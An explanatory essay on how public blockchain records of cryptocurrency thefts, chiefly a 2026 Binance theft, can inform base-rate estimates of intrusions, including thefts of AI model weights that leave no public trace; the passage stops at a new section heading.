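# Public blockchains as a record of successful intrusions, and what it says about thefts that leave no trace

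## How a blockchain records ownership, and what a base rate is

A public blockchain is a list of transactions that many computers maintain together and anyone can read. Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies run on one. When a thief takes coins, the transfer appears on this public ledger like any other payment. Most other thefts from computer systems leave no public record. A spy who copies a firm's designs or the file containing a trained AI model leaves the original in place, so the owner may never find out. Cryptocurrency thefts are therefore an unusually open record of successful intrusions, and may help in estimating how often firms lose things to intruders.

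### Keys, addresses and signatures

Coins exist only as entries in the ledger. Each entry assigns an amount to an address, a string of letters and digits that works much like an account number. Anyone who knows the matching private key, a very large secret number, can spend that amount. A wallet holds private keys rather than coins. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, defines it as software or hardware that stores these keys, derives addresses, shows balances and signs transactions.

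A private key is like a password that nobody can change. The SEC's *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a bulletin from staff at the US securities regulator, warns that an owner who loses the key permanently loses access to the coins. An owner who suspects somebody else has a copy can only try to move the coins to a new address with a new key before the other person takes them.

To make a payment, the wallet writes a transaction and signs it. A digital signature is a number that the wallet computes from the private key and the transaction. Anyone can check it against the public key, a second number paired with the private key. The owner can share the public key freely because nobody can in practice work out the private key from it. Nakamoto's pseudonymous 2008 paper *Bitcoin*, which set out the design, defines a coin as a chain of such signatures. Each owner signs a hash (a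 short fingerprint computed from data) of the previous transaction together with the next owner's public key, so a payee can trace the coin back through its previous owners.

The network checks only the signature. A thief with a copy of the key can produce a signature as valid as the owner's, so the network accepts the payment. The ledger doesn't mark any payment as a theft. Someone with outside knowledge has to identify it, usually the owner or a person who knows whose address it was and finds the payment odd.

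Addresses also don't carry names. Nakamoto compared this to the tape of a stock exchange, which gives the time and size of each trade but not the parties, and advised users to create a new pair of keys for every transaction. But a payment can combine amounts received earlier at different addresses, and Nakamoto conceded that such a payment reveals that the amounts all had the same owner. Anyone who identifies the owner of one of those addresses therefore identifies the owner of the others.

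### The spend-once rule and confirmation

A signature does nothing to stop an owner from signing the same coin over to two people. The traditional remedy is a central institution, a bank or mint, that sees every payment and rejects the second one. Nakamoto wanted to do without the institution and keep the rule. Of two payments that spend the same coin, the earlier counts. But a payee can be sure that no earlier payment exists only by knowing about every payment there has been, and so all transactions have to be public. Publicity was the price of doing without a bank, and a thief who moves bitcoin pays it along with everyone else. (A few later currencies, such as Monero, use heavier cryptography to hide the amounts and the parties.)

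The payer's wallet sends the signed transaction to the network's computers, or nodes, which pass it on to one another. The nodes check the signature, check that nobody has already spent the coin, and gather new transactions into a batch called a block. To add its block to the ledger, a node must vary a number inside the block until the hash of the whole block begins with a required number of zeros. Finding such a number takes a great many tries, but checking it takes only one. The node that succeeds sends its block to the others, which accept it by starting work on a new block that contains its hash. Nakamoto's calculations assumed a new block every ten minutes. Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, uses a different method to choose who adds the next block and adds one about every twelve seconds.

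A transaction has its first confirmation when it enters a block and gains another with each block added on top. To rewrite an old entry, an attacker would have to redo the puzzle for that block and every later one while the rest of the network keeps adding blocks. Nakamoto modelled this as a race in which q is the chance that the attacker finds the next block and p is the chance that an honest node does. If p is larger than q, an attacker who is z blocks behind eventually catches up with probability (q/p)^z; otherwise the attacker is certain to catch up. The payee's risk is somewhat higher than this formula gives, because the attacker may have been building blocks in secret while the payee waited, so Nakamoto averaged over the possible head starts. On that calculation, an attacker with a tenth of the computing power succeeds about 20% of the time if the payee waits for one block and about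 0.02% of the time if the payee waits for six. If the attacker has three tenths, the payee has to wait for 24 blocks before the chance drops below 0.1%.

An attacker who builds a longer chain than the honest nodes can still only take back their own payments. Honest nodes reject any transaction without a valid signature, so computing power alone does not let anyone spend another person's coins. Thieves therefore target the keys or the systems that use them.

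According to NIST's *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019), nobody can change a transaction after it is published under normal operation, so the victim of a theft has no bank to ask for a reversal. Once the thief's payment is confirmed, the owner's key is still genuine but can no longer spend those coins. Unlike someone whose file has been copied, the owner no longer has what was stolen.

### Coins held by an exchange

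Many of the owners discussed here are firms, such as exchanges. An exchange is a business through which customers buy, sell and store cryptocurrency. The exchange controls the private keys to the coins customers leave there, and each customer has only a login and a claim on the firm.

*Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers* (2026), a study of such firms in Austria, describes a typical wallet layout. Customers send coins to deposit addresses. A main hot wallet collects them, pays out withdrawals, and occasionally exchanges coins with the warm and cold wallets used for secure storage and large transfers. A hot wallet's signing system is connected to the internet, which lets the exchange process withdrawals automatically, while a cold wallet's keys stay offline. Exchanges keep most customer funds in cold wallets and a smaller portion in hot wallets,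 according to *Attacker gets away with up to $3 billion from Binance* (White, 2026).

Cold storage is safer, but an attacker may still be able to guess a key if it was generated with too little randomness. Fortune (2026) reported such a flaw in Coldcard, a small device that keeps bitcoin keys offline. A 2021 software update had weakened the randomness used to create the device's recovery phrases, the lists of words from which an owner can regenerate lost keys. An attacker who can guess the phrase doesn't need the device. A thief may be able to steal from a hot wallet without obtaining the key at all. After billions of dollars were stolen from the exchange Binance in October 2026, its *Security Incident Update* reported no evidence of a leaked key and suggested that the attacker had submitted withdrawals from inside the firm's own systems.

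An exchange also keeps private records of ownership. It commonly pools customers' coins at a few addresses and tracks in its own database how much belongs to each customer. When one customer sells to another on the same exchange, the exchange can record the sale in its database without changing the blockchain. New York's financial regulator, NYDFS (2023), expected firms to keep customers' coins separate from their own, both on the blockchain and in internal ledger accounts. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), the regulator's updated guidance of September 2025 permits pooled wallets if internal records keep each customer's share identifiable and current.

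Suppose an exchange holds 1,000 coins and owes its customers 1,000, and then 100 coins leave. Anyone who knows the exchange's addresses can see that 900 remain. If customers withdrew the 100, the exchange now owes 900 and can still cover its debts, but if a thief took them, it still owes 1,000. The two cases can look the same on the ledger because the exchange records what it owes in its private books, so outsiders may see the coins leave without being able to tell that they were stolen. *LPOR* (2026), a proposal for letting customers check an exchange's solvency, notes that publishing addresses reveals a firm's assets but not its liabilities. It cites the failures of the exchanges Mt. Gox and FTX as reasons not to take solvency on trust.

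### Model weights

AI developers worry most about a different kind of file. A trained AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. The research organisation RAND (2024) studied how to protect weights, and singled them out because they combine everything expensive about a model: the computing power, data and improvements in method that went into training it. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. It estimated that running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

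That difference is why a thief would want the weights. Rebuilding a model takes all the ingredients of training, but someone with a full copy of the weights needs only computers to run it on and the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. RAND thought a thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. The thief can also run the copy without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, which is a second reason, apart from the money, to guard the weights of a model capable enough to help with serious harm. None of this applies to models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

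RAND put the largest model weights at terabytes, and that size makes an unauthorised transfer easier to spot than the theft of a short document. An able intruder can still copy the weights and leave without altering the original, as SecurityWeek points out, and no public ledger records the copying.

### Base rates

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a group of comparable cases, and forecasters use it as a starting estimate for a new case. In an invented example, forty exchanges operate for five years each, which makes 200 firm-years, and thieves succeed six times. Six divided by 200 is 0.03 thefts per firm-year, or roughly a 3% chance that a given exchange suffers a theft in a given year. An insurer considering a forty-first exchange would start at 3% and adjust up or down for whatever is known about that firm. The forecaster has to decide which firms are comparable, and must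 include exchanges that have since closed for the years they were open, because counting only the survivors would make the business look safer than it was.

Six thefts is also a small sample. If thefts occur independently and at a steady rate, the usual 95% interval around that 3% runs from about 1.1% to 6.5%. More data will narrow the interval but won't correct for thefts missing from the record. Suppose half of all thefts stay hidden and the insurer now has ten times the data, 2,000 firm-years with 60 known thefts. The estimate is still 3%, with an interval of about 2.3% to 3.9%, but the true rate is 6%. The insurer is now more confident in a wrong estimate and can't detect the error from the data.

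This is why estimators would like a record in which successful attacks are hard to hide, even if it is small and comes from an unusual part of the economy. They don't need a count of failed attempts to estimate thefts per firm-year, but they do need one to estimate the chance that a given attempt succeeds. A blockchain can't provide that count, because a break-in that moves no coins leaves no entry on it.

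### From break-in to blame

A theft that ends up fully known to the public has gone through five stages.

1. The intruder gets in. This is the intrusion, meaning unauthorised access to a firm's systems, whether or not anything goes missing afterwards. The period from first access to discovery or theft is the time inside, which the security trade calls dwell time.
2. The intruder takes something. Coins move to another address, or a protected file goes out as a copy. Some intrusions never get this far.
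3. Somebody notices, either the victim or an outsider.
4. The victim discloses the theft to the public or the authorities. A firm can know of a theft for a long time and keep quiet.
5. Somebody names the thief. This is attribution, and it is a judgement that the accused may dispute.

The Binance theft went through all five stages within a few months, including an FBI attribution to a North Korean group and a North Korean denial (Greig, 2026, *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*). Other thefts stall partway, and the theft of a copied file may never get past the second stage as far as its owner knows. Anyone who estimates thefts by counting disclosures will miss it.

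The ledger is plainly relevant to the taking of coins, since any transfer on the blockchain must be recorded there. How much it helps with the earlier break-in, or with later notice, disclosure and attribution, must be judged separately for each stage. An estimator must also decide whether the rate for exchanges applies to other targets. If thieves succeed against 3% of exchanges a year, on a record where success is hard to hide, 3% might also be a fair starting point for the theft of model weights, or the estimator might need to raise it to allow for thefts that nobody would see.

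## Why a cryptocurrency theft is seen within minutes

A count of thefts from exchanges is a good guide to the true rate only if few successful thefts are missing from it. The argument that few are missing has four premises:

1. Coins cannot move without a public transaction.
2. The owner loses what the thief gains.
3. Outsiders can tell whose wallet the thief emptied.
4. Outsiders profit from saying so.

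The claims about transactions and losses follow from how a blockchain works, so they should hold for an unknown investor as well as for a famous exchange. The claims about outsiders hold only if somebody has already connected the address with its owner and thinks the news worth publishing. That is very likely for a large exchange and less likely for an obscure owner. The theft from Binance on 29 October 2026 is the kind of case where the argument works best, so it can't show how often the argument fails.

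### Moving coins

Every transfer on the ledger is public, so a thief cannot move coins secretly. But copying the private key needed to spend them adds nothing to the ledger, and until the thief uses the copy, both thief and owner can spend the coins. During that time, the theft is as hard to notice as the copying of any other file. Thieves have reason to hurry, since the owner may spend the coins or move them to a new key, but a patient thief might wait for the balance to grow. The time of a transfer on the ledger therefore doesn't show when the thief obtained the key.

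The private records of exchanges create another gap. Someone who breaks into a customer's account can send the balance to a second account at the same exchange without any public transaction, and a later transfer out of the exchange looks like an ordinary withdrawal. Outsiders can therefore see a theft from an exchange much more easily than a theft from one of its customers. Thefts of currencies built for secrecy, such as Monero, are also harder to see.

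A thief can't take a firm's bitcoin or ether (Ethereum's own currency) without making a public transaction, but can hold a working key to the funds for months without making one.

### Losing them

The owner of stolen coins can discover the loss by checking a balance, which is far easier than finding out that somebody has read a file.

The owner loses at least as much money as the thief gains, though the two amounts don't match exactly. Much of what the thief took from Binance was in stablecoins, tokens designed to stay worth a dollar each. The company that issues a stablecoin can freeze the tokens at any address, so the thief wanted to get rid of them. According to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), the thief sold about 325 million USDT, the stablecoin issued by Tether, at roughly $2,650 per ether while ether was trading at $2,300 to $2,350. The analysis firm Bitquery estimated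 that the thief lost about $119 million in total to bad prices. A further $2.7 billion or so was frozen, so the thief could not spend it. These differences don't affect the argument, which depends only on the owner's loss.

A bigger difficulty is that an exchange can lose coins without affecting its customers. A social media post that White reproduces put Binance's assets under custody at $144 billion, so $6.36 billion would be about 4.4% of the total. An exchange with that much left could go on paying withdrawals for a long time. The theft affected Binance's customers quickly because the thief emptied the hot wallets that pay withdrawals, and the firm then closed them for checks. Missing coins ensure that an exchange can discover a theft, but it might be able to say nothing if it quietly refilled its hot wallets from cold storage.

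### The Binance theft by the clock

Binance said the theft began at 20:05 UTC, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026). The intruders had been in its systems since at least 20 October. The tracing firm TRM Labs published its first account the same day as the theft. Its post *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* counted transfers out of Binance wallets on ten blockchains. Most of the money left in about 20 minutes, according to a passage from the post quoted in the Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026).

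The table combines several accounts. *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026) gives the times of the first outside alert and the public statements in New York time, converted here to UTC. Novaknown reports TRM's times for the freezes. Circle issues USDC, the other leading stablecoin.

| Time (UTC) | Minutes after first transfers | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
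| 20:05 | 0 | Coins begin to leave Binance's wallets | EconoTimes |
| about 20:24 | 19 | Main sweep of the wallets | Novaknown |
| 20:38 | 33 | Taylor Monahan, a researcher at the security collective SEAL, contacts Tether | Chowdhary |
| 21:01 | 56 | Tether freezes 971 million USDT | Novaknown |
| 21:04 | 59 | Circle freezes 823 million USDC | Novaknown |
| by 21:15 | 70 at most | The news account Tree News reports Tether's freeze and a likely hack of Binance | White |
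| 21:15 | 70 | Binance acknowledges a "potential security issue" | Chowdhary |
| 21:18 | 73 | Circle's chief executive announces its freeze | Chowdhary |
| about 21:25 | 80 | Tether's chief executive announces that it has frozen more than $1.5 billion | Chowdhary |
| 22:01 | 116 | Ripple freezes 40.5 million of its own dollar tokens | Novaknown |
| 00:08 | 243 | The emergency council of Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, removes about $30 million from the thief's wallet | Novaknown |
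| 02:23 | 378 | Binance estimates the impact at $6.3 billion and announces that it has suspended deposits and withdrawals | Binance |

Binance's last notice doesn't include a time zone, but UTC is consistent with the Associated Press report, which dated the estimate to late Thursday. The reported response times of 37 minutes for Tether and 40 minutes for Circle are measured from the main sweep. Both companies acted nearly an hour after the first transfers.

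Outsiders told the public first. Changpeng Zhao, who founded Binance but no longer runs it, wrote at 21:15 that the incident did look like a hack. He was replying to the Tree News post, which noted that Binance still hadn't given an update. Binance's first statement came in the same minute and didn't mention a theft.

It is less clear who raised the alarm first in private. Chowdhary's account starts with Monahan's message to Tether. *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (Weeks and Kharif, 2026) attributes the freezes to requests from Binance and the US government. Both accounts can be true if Monahan's message and those requests reached the issuers separately. In that case, Binance was already telling other companies about the theft while it was silent in public, and the Tree News report of a freeze was partly a result of Binance's own request. Monahan's message is better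 evidence that outsiders would have caught the theft without Binance's help. It came 33 minutes after the first transfers and 37 minutes before Binance's first public statement, and was presumably based on the transfers themselves.

### Why the totals differed

Analysts soon published totals ranging from White's $5.5 billion to $6.4 billion from Chainalysis, another tracing firm. They all used the same transactions, but the ledger lists amounts of coins moving between addresses. To calculate a loss in dollars, an analyst has to decide which addresses belong to the thief and what the coins are worth.

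The largest disagreement was over whether the thief held about $1.4 billion in bitcoin that Arkham, a firm that labels addresses with their owners' names, had attributed to the theft. White doubted it and thought some of Binance's own funds might be in the count. After the freezes, the thief still controlled up to $3 billion if the bitcoin was included, or perhaps $1.5 billion if it wasn't. TRM later attributed more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin to the thief, worth about $2.4 billion together. The ether was worth about $1 billion at that day's market price, which leaves about $1.4 billion for the bitcoin, so TRM was probably counting the same coins White had doubted.

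The estimates also vary with coin prices. TRM valued the transfers at $6.36 billion when they occurred and at $6.23 billion when it reported them, according to EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026). White left some of the smaller tokens out of the $5.5 billion because nobody would have paid the listed price for so many at once. White also objected that Arkham's early total of $5.9 billion included frozen tokens, which belong in a measure of what Binance lost but not of what the thief could use.

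The totals also depend on when each count was made. By early the next morning, Arkham's had risen to $6.01 billion, according to Whale Alert's *Arkham says Binance hack caused $6.01 billion in losses* (2026). Chowdhary describes the thief draining wallets on at least four blockchains, while TRM found ten, and an analyst who followed fewer blockchains would have found a smaller loss.

Binance's report of 3 November put the loss at $6.34 billion, within half a percent of TRM's first figure. Binance was working with tracing companies by then, so the two figures may not be independent. Even so, outsiders had measured the loss within hours about as well as Binance did with its own records. The differences between estimates hardly matter for a base rate, because every analyst counted one theft from one exchange.

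### Bybit, February 2025

The previous record was the theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, which the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) dates to about 21 February 2025. Outsiders reacted quickly then too. TRM Labs' *The Bybit Hack* describes how the firm labelled the addresses as hacked almost immediately and followed the coins in real time.

Almost all of the coins stolen from Bybit were ether, which no company can freeze. Weeks after the theft, companies had frozen about $43 million, or 3% of the total, compared with 42% in the Binance theft by Novaknown's calculation. Large freezes by stablecoin issuers helped publicise the Binance theft, but the Bybit theft became just as public with very little frozen.

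Tracking the stolen coins was harder than detecting the theft. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* cites a public update in which Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said the thieves had converted 86.29% of the ether to bitcoin by 20 March. They had also begun to use mixers, services that combine many people's coins to obscure who paid whom. Investigators eventually lost track of more than $1 billion. That mattered to Bybit, which wanted the coins back, but it doesn't affect a count of thefts, because a theft can be counted without knowing where the coins are now.

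### What the ledger forces into the open

The ledger is only part of the reason the Binance theft became public so fast. The transfers appeared on it with their amounts, times and addresses, and no victim could have prevented that. The freezes were public too, because an issuer freezes an address with a transaction of its own.

Binance also owes its customers their coins on demand. When it suspended withdrawals, every customer who tried to take money out learned that something was wrong, whether or not they could read a blockchain. Some had borrowed to make bets and could not add collateral while deposits were closed, so the exchange sold off their positions. Any firm that holds other people's money would face the same pressure, even without a public ledger.

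It also had to ask for help quickly. Weeks and Kharif report that until recently Circle would freeze coins only after receiving a court order. A thief can move everything long before a judge decides. Binance's report put the assets frozen or intercepted at about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. A firm that kept quiet to protect its reputation would have risked losing that chance to recover funds. No issuer could freeze most of Bybit's coins, so acting quickly could recover far less in that case.

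Other companies had their own money to protect. The thief deposited 60 million USDT with Aave, a lending service that runs on the blockchain, and borrowed about 19,760 ether against it. If such a deposit is frozen, the lender may never recover the loan. Aave then closed the affected markets, and the exchange Coinbase blocked transactions with the compromised wallets. Both had to know which addresses to refuse, so any outsider's warning was directly useful to them.

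Finally, tracing firms sell what they learn from the ledger. TRM offers software for investigators and for companies that must avoid handling stolen money, and the page with its first post on Binance also invites readers to request a demonstration. Whale Alert sells alerts about large transactions. A fast and accurate account of a record theft is good advertising for these firms. Publicity helps them much less when the victim is small and unknown, so they probably have less incentive to report smaller thefts. They also benefit from being first, which could lead to false alarms or inflated totals, although TRM's total held up.

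Some outsiders profit from watching without needing to tell anyone. Bitquery calculated that traders and automated programs made $59.9 million from price gaps created by the thief's hurried sales. They only had to react to the trades, and had no stake in whether the public knew where the coins came from. Outsiders who sell warnings or information do profit from speaking, and there are many of them around the large exchanges.

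### The same loss at a bank

Suppose the same $6.36 billion had left a bank through entries in its private books and messages to other banks. The bank's staff would discover the loss, at the latest, when they compared its records with those of the banks that received the payments. They would then have good reason to call those banks and ask them to hold the funds.

But all of this could happen in confidence. The receiving banks, the police and a regulator would know, and depositors would notice only if the bank stopped paying them. Outsiders like Monahan could not see the payments, and no tracing firm could publish a total that evening. A $6 billion shortfall would probably still become public through a leak, a regulator or the next set of accounts, but perhaps weeks or months later, and after the bank had given its own version of events.

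A large bank that lost $6 million might never have to explain it in public, because it could absorb that much among its ordinary losses. A blockchain records a $6 million transfer as fully as a $6 billion one, though someone still has to pick it out from the day's other payments.

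## The break-in before the theft, which the ledger does not show

The first public trace of the Binance theft dates from 20:05 UTC on 29 October 2026. By then, the intruders had been targeting the firm's engineers for about five months. They moved no coins in that time, so they added nothing to the ledger, and almost everything known about those months comes from Binance's own investigation.

### Binance from June to October

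Binance published its incident report on 3 November. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, quotes much of it, and Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, adds some of the earlier steps. In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool he had found through a search engine. Binance noticed the infection, replaced his computer and changed his credentials. The intruders lost their access, but they had already learned what he worked on and who his colleagues were.

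In September they contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, through a recruitment site. After several interviews with a company that didn't exist, he downloaded a test assignment onto his work computer. The assignment contained malware that the firm's security software missed. On 20 October the intruders used his computer and an internal AI tool to take over the computers of two wallet developers, one of whom was the engineer from June. Nine days later they used that engineer's stolen credentials to carry out the theft.

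| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | What the intruders did | Binance's response at the time | New entries on the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Infected a wallet engineer's computer | Replaced the computer and credentials | None |
| September | Infected a second engineer's computer | None reported | None |
| 20 October | Took over two wallet developers' computers | None reported | None |
| 29 October, 17:15 to 19:56 | Logged in to one of those computers and prepared the theft | None reported | None |
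| 29 October, from 20:05 | Moved the coins | Acknowledged a security issue at 21:15 | Transfers out of Binance's wallets |

Even on the last day, nearly three hours passed between the login and the first transfer.

The entries that did appear reveal little about the break-in. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack*, written the day after the theft, found that control of one of the firm's Ethereum hot wallets had passed to the attacker's code at 20:20, four minutes before the main sweep. The handover carried a valid signature from the wallet, but a thief with a copied key, an intruder misusing the signing system or a dishonest employee could have produced the same entry.

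Outsiders measured the loss almost exactly on the first evening, but the explanation of the break-in took five days and changed during that time. According to Claims Journal's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews in $6.3 Billion Heist* (2026), Binance first said that the attackers may have compromised one software engineer's laptop. It then reported "additional points of breach" without saying what they were, and the full account followed on 3 November.

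Anyone can check the transfers, but only Binance and the investigators it allows in can check the dates in June and September. The firm also has a reason to describe the campaign as long and sophisticated, because that reflects better on it than a failure to control what engineers install on their laptops. A security specialist whom Muncaster quotes raised that failure, though he added that developers' laptops are among the hardest machines to lock down. The dates are still probably right, because admitting to a warning in June and a missed infection in September doesn't especially flatter the firm.

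Binance also said it had detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. That total includes only attacks Binance noticed, and the firm may have counted a crude phishing message and an infected computer as one attack each, so adding the theft does not show that one attack in 58 succeeded. If Binance counted the June infection as prevented, then one of the prevented attacks supplied information for the successful one.

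### How long the intruders were inside

The security collective SEAL has estimated how long TraderTraitor, the North Korean group that the FBI blames for the Binance theft, was inside its victims' systems before several thefts. SEAL (2026) gives eight weeks at Binance, six at the exchange Bitget and six at LayerZero, a company whose software carries messages between blockchains. It concludes that "the intrusion was there to be found" during those weeks.

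The ledger gives the end date for such an estimate. To find the start date, investigators search the victim's records for the earliest trace of the intruder, such as a login, a file or a message from a fake recruiter. They depend on evidence that the victim kept and the intruder failed to delete.

The figure for LayerZero is the easiest to check. LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) says the breach began on 6 March, when an attacker tricked one of the company's developers, and the theft followed on 18 April, 43 days (just over six weeks) later. SEAL may have taken its figure from the same dates, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

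Less is public about Bitget. Its security systems detected unauthorised transfers at 18:31 UTC on 24 September, according to The Hacker News' *Bitget Says Suspected North Korean Hackers Stole $351.6M After Backend Compromise* (2026). By the next day, Bitget knew what it had lost and that the thief had fed false transaction data to its wallet system, but not how the thief had got in. It had hired two outside firms to investigate. SEAL's figure of six weeks would put the start of the break-in around 13 August, and the evidence for that must have turned up later.

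For Binance, the time between break-in and theft depends on what counts as the break-in. The theft came nine days after the intruders took over the wallet developers' computers, four to eight weeks after the approach in September, and 17 to 21 weeks after the infection in June. Counting from June would include a period in which the intruders may have had no access. SEAL's figure of eight weeks puts the start in the first days of September. Since the second engineer sat through several interviews before he downloaded anything, SEAL probably counted from the first contact or rounded up.

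These figures are therefore rough. They measure the time since the first known trace, perhaps to within a week or two, and the intruder would have been inside longer if there was an earlier trace that nobody found. The figures could also be too low because they include only intrusions that ended in a theft, which leaves out intruders who are still waiting inside an exchange.

The three estimates average just under seven weeks, a delay that hardly affects a base rate. If intrusions begin at a steady pace and all take seven weeks to end in a theft, a five-year record will miss only about 3% of them, the ones that began in the last seven weeks. The delay matters much more to anyone asking whether a particular exchange is safe today. On SEAL's figures, the group was inside Bitget and Binance at the same time for about three weeks in September, and for most of that period nobody could have learned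 of either intrusion from the ledger.

Counting thefts by the firm that lost the coins can also miss the firm that was broken into. In the LayerZero case, the intruders broke into LayerZero, but the stolen tokens, worth about $292 million, came from Kelp DAO, a service whose bridge for moving tokens between blockchains relied on LayerZero's software. Such a count assigns the theft to Kelp DAO and records nothing against LayerZero, although LayerZero's defences failed first.

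### The same tools at a firm with no coins

*Don't Call Us, We'll Call Your APIs*, published by the security company SentinelOne on 18 September 2026, describes an intrusion that could never have appeared on a ledger. After LayerZero's breach became public, SentinelOne searched the data it collects from computers for two backdoors (programs that give an intruder continuing access) that TraderTraitor had installed at LayerZero. It found both on a laptop at a small IT services provider in India that had nothing to do with cryptocurrency. The laptop belonged to an engineer who managed cloud systems on most working days, and it held credentials for cloud services and gave access to source code.

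Both backdoors were on the laptop by 18 March and became active on 29 March. SentinelOne couldn't prove how they had arrived, so 18 March is only the latest date on which the intrusion could have begun. The group was also inside LayerZero during those weeks, and that intrusion ended in a theft that anyone could see. The intruders seem to have given up on the firm in India, which SentinelOne believes offered too little of value for them to continue.

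The intruders could have copied credentials or source code from that laptop without the firm losing the use of either, and there were no coins to go missing.

The case came to light because the same group had stolen coins somewhere else. The Kelp DAO theft led to an investigation of LayerZero, which produced a description of the backdoors that SentinelOne could then search for. A theft on the ledger can therefore expose intrusions that the ledger does not record, but only if at least one victim has lost something visible. If the group had only read files at LayerZero and left, SentinelOne might have had no reason to look in India.

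The number of similar firms is also unclear. SentinelOne found more of the fake job assignments online, but knew little about what happened to the people who downloaded them. It can search only computers it collects data from, and other small IT firms may not use its software.

### Keys that thieves copy and use later

Copying a private key is theft in the same sense as copying a design or a file of model weights, but the ledger records only the later theft of coins, if there is one.

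The best-known example began at LastPass, a company that stores customers' passwords in encrypted files called vaults. Intruders got into its systems between August and October 2022, and in December the company told customers that the intruders had copied backups of their vaults. Some customers had kept the recovery phrases for their cryptocurrency wallets in their vaults.

The thieves still had to get past the encryption, which depended on each customer's master password. With their own copy of a vault, they could guess passwords for as long as they liked without LastPass or the customer seeing the attempts. Changing the master password afterwards did not protect the copy, so customers had to move their coins before a thief guessed correctly.

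The largest theft linked to the breach took place on 30 January 2024, at least fifteen months after the copying. US prosecutors said in a forfeiture complaint filed in northern California in March 2025 that a single victim had lost about $150 million. They sought to recover about $24 million that investigators had traced and seized. They also connected the theft with the 2022 breach of an online password manager, which the journalist Brian Krebs identified as LastPass.

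Smaller thefts had begun much earlier. Krebs reported in September 2023 that Taylor Monahan, who later raised the alarm over Binance, and other researchers had linked more than $35 million in thefts from over 150 people since December 2022. The thieves often sent several victims' coins to the same address, so the researchers could use the ledger to find more victims. They then asked each victim where they had kept their recovery phrase. The common answer was LastPass, which the researchers learned from these interviews and not from the ledger.

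This evidence is circumstantial, and LastPass has said it knows of no conclusive proof connecting the thefts to its breach. A few victims may have lost their keys in some other way. But it would be a strange coincidence if so many people who were otherwise careful with their keys shared this one habit by chance.

If the link is right, one intrusion led to more than 150 thefts from people whose own computers the thieves may never have entered. LastPass, whose systems the intruders broke into, held none of the coins, so a record of thefts by owner has no entry for it, just as it has none for LayerZero. The delay between copying a key and stealing the coins is also long enough to affect a base rate. If every theft came fifteen months after the copying, a five-year record would miss a quarter of the cases in which somebody had already copied the key.

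Coldcard, the offline storage device whose keys turned out to be guessable, is an even more extreme case. Fortune reported thefts of $116 million in August 2026, about five years after the software update that introduced the flaw. A thief didn't have to break into anything, so there was no intrusion for the victim to detect and no log of when the thief first had the key. The payments would look the same whether some thieves had held keys for years or all of them had found the flaw that summer.

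### What a count of thefts measures

The ledger records completed thefts by people who managed to get control of coins and chose to move them. The rate at which this happens is the product of three quantities:

thefts per firm-year = i × k × s

Here i is the number of intrusions per firm-year, k is the share of intrusions in which the intruder gains the ability to move coins, and s is the share of those intruders who go on to do it. (This leaves aside thefts through another company, as at Kelp DAO, and thefts that nobody recognises.)

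Different combinations of break-in, access and theft rates can produce the same count. An observed rate of 3% a year could mean that intruders get into every firm once a year on average, reach the coins 5% of the time and take them in 60% of those cases. It could also mean that they get into three firms in ten each year, reach the coins 10% of the time and always take them when they do. The first combination implies over three times as many intrusions as the second, which would matter a great deal to a firm that worries about intruders reading its files.

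The June infection at Binance counts towards i but not k, because the firm stopped it before the intruders could move anything. The Indian firm counts towards a version of i for companies without coins, for which k is zero by definition. A spy who reads an exchange's customer records and leaves also counts towards i, and may count towards k if the spy could have reached the keys. None of these cases adds to the number of thefts on the ledger.

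### Would an intruder with the keys leave the coins alone?

If s is close to one, the ledger is a good record of how often intruders reach the keys, though it is little help in counting intrusions that stop short of them. We can't estimate s from the thefts alone, because every thief in the record chose to take the coins.

An intruder who wants money risks losing access by waiting. Suppose that each week there is a chance h that the owner moves the coins, changes the keys or finds the intruder, and that the amount within reach grows by a fraction g. Waiting a week increases the expected haul only if (1 − h)(1 + g) > 1, or g > h/(1 − h). With a 5% weekly risk of losing access, the amount would have to grow by more than about 5.3% a week. An intruder who has one wallet and expects to reach ten more might well wait, but one who has little left to gain should take the coins.

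The known delays fit this. The nine days at Binance look like preparation, and the thieves probably spent some of the fifteen months after the LastPass breach guessing passwords. Neither case suggests that thieves with usable keys often decide against using them. SentinelOne describes TraderTraitor as financially motivated, and s is probably high for a group like that.

Other intruders have better reasons to leave the coins alone. Taking coins reveals the intrusion, so a spy who wants to keep reading an exchange's customer records would lose that access by stealing from its wallets. An employee might copy a key and then lose the nerve to use it. Some intruders may not recognise what they have, especially if it is a recovery phrase among thousands of other stolen notes. A security researcher who finds a way to the keys may simply tell the owner.

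If a tenth of the intruders who reach the keys never use them, the ledger records 90% of these break-ins, and if half never do, it records only half. A firm could try to measure how many intruders leave the keys unused by planting keys to small, real balances where only an intruder would find them, then recording who opens the file and whether the coins move. The result would apply best to careless thieves, because a patient one might recognise the trap and would be unlikely to risk access to a whole exchange for a small balance.

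## Thefts that went unrecognised, and counts that disagree

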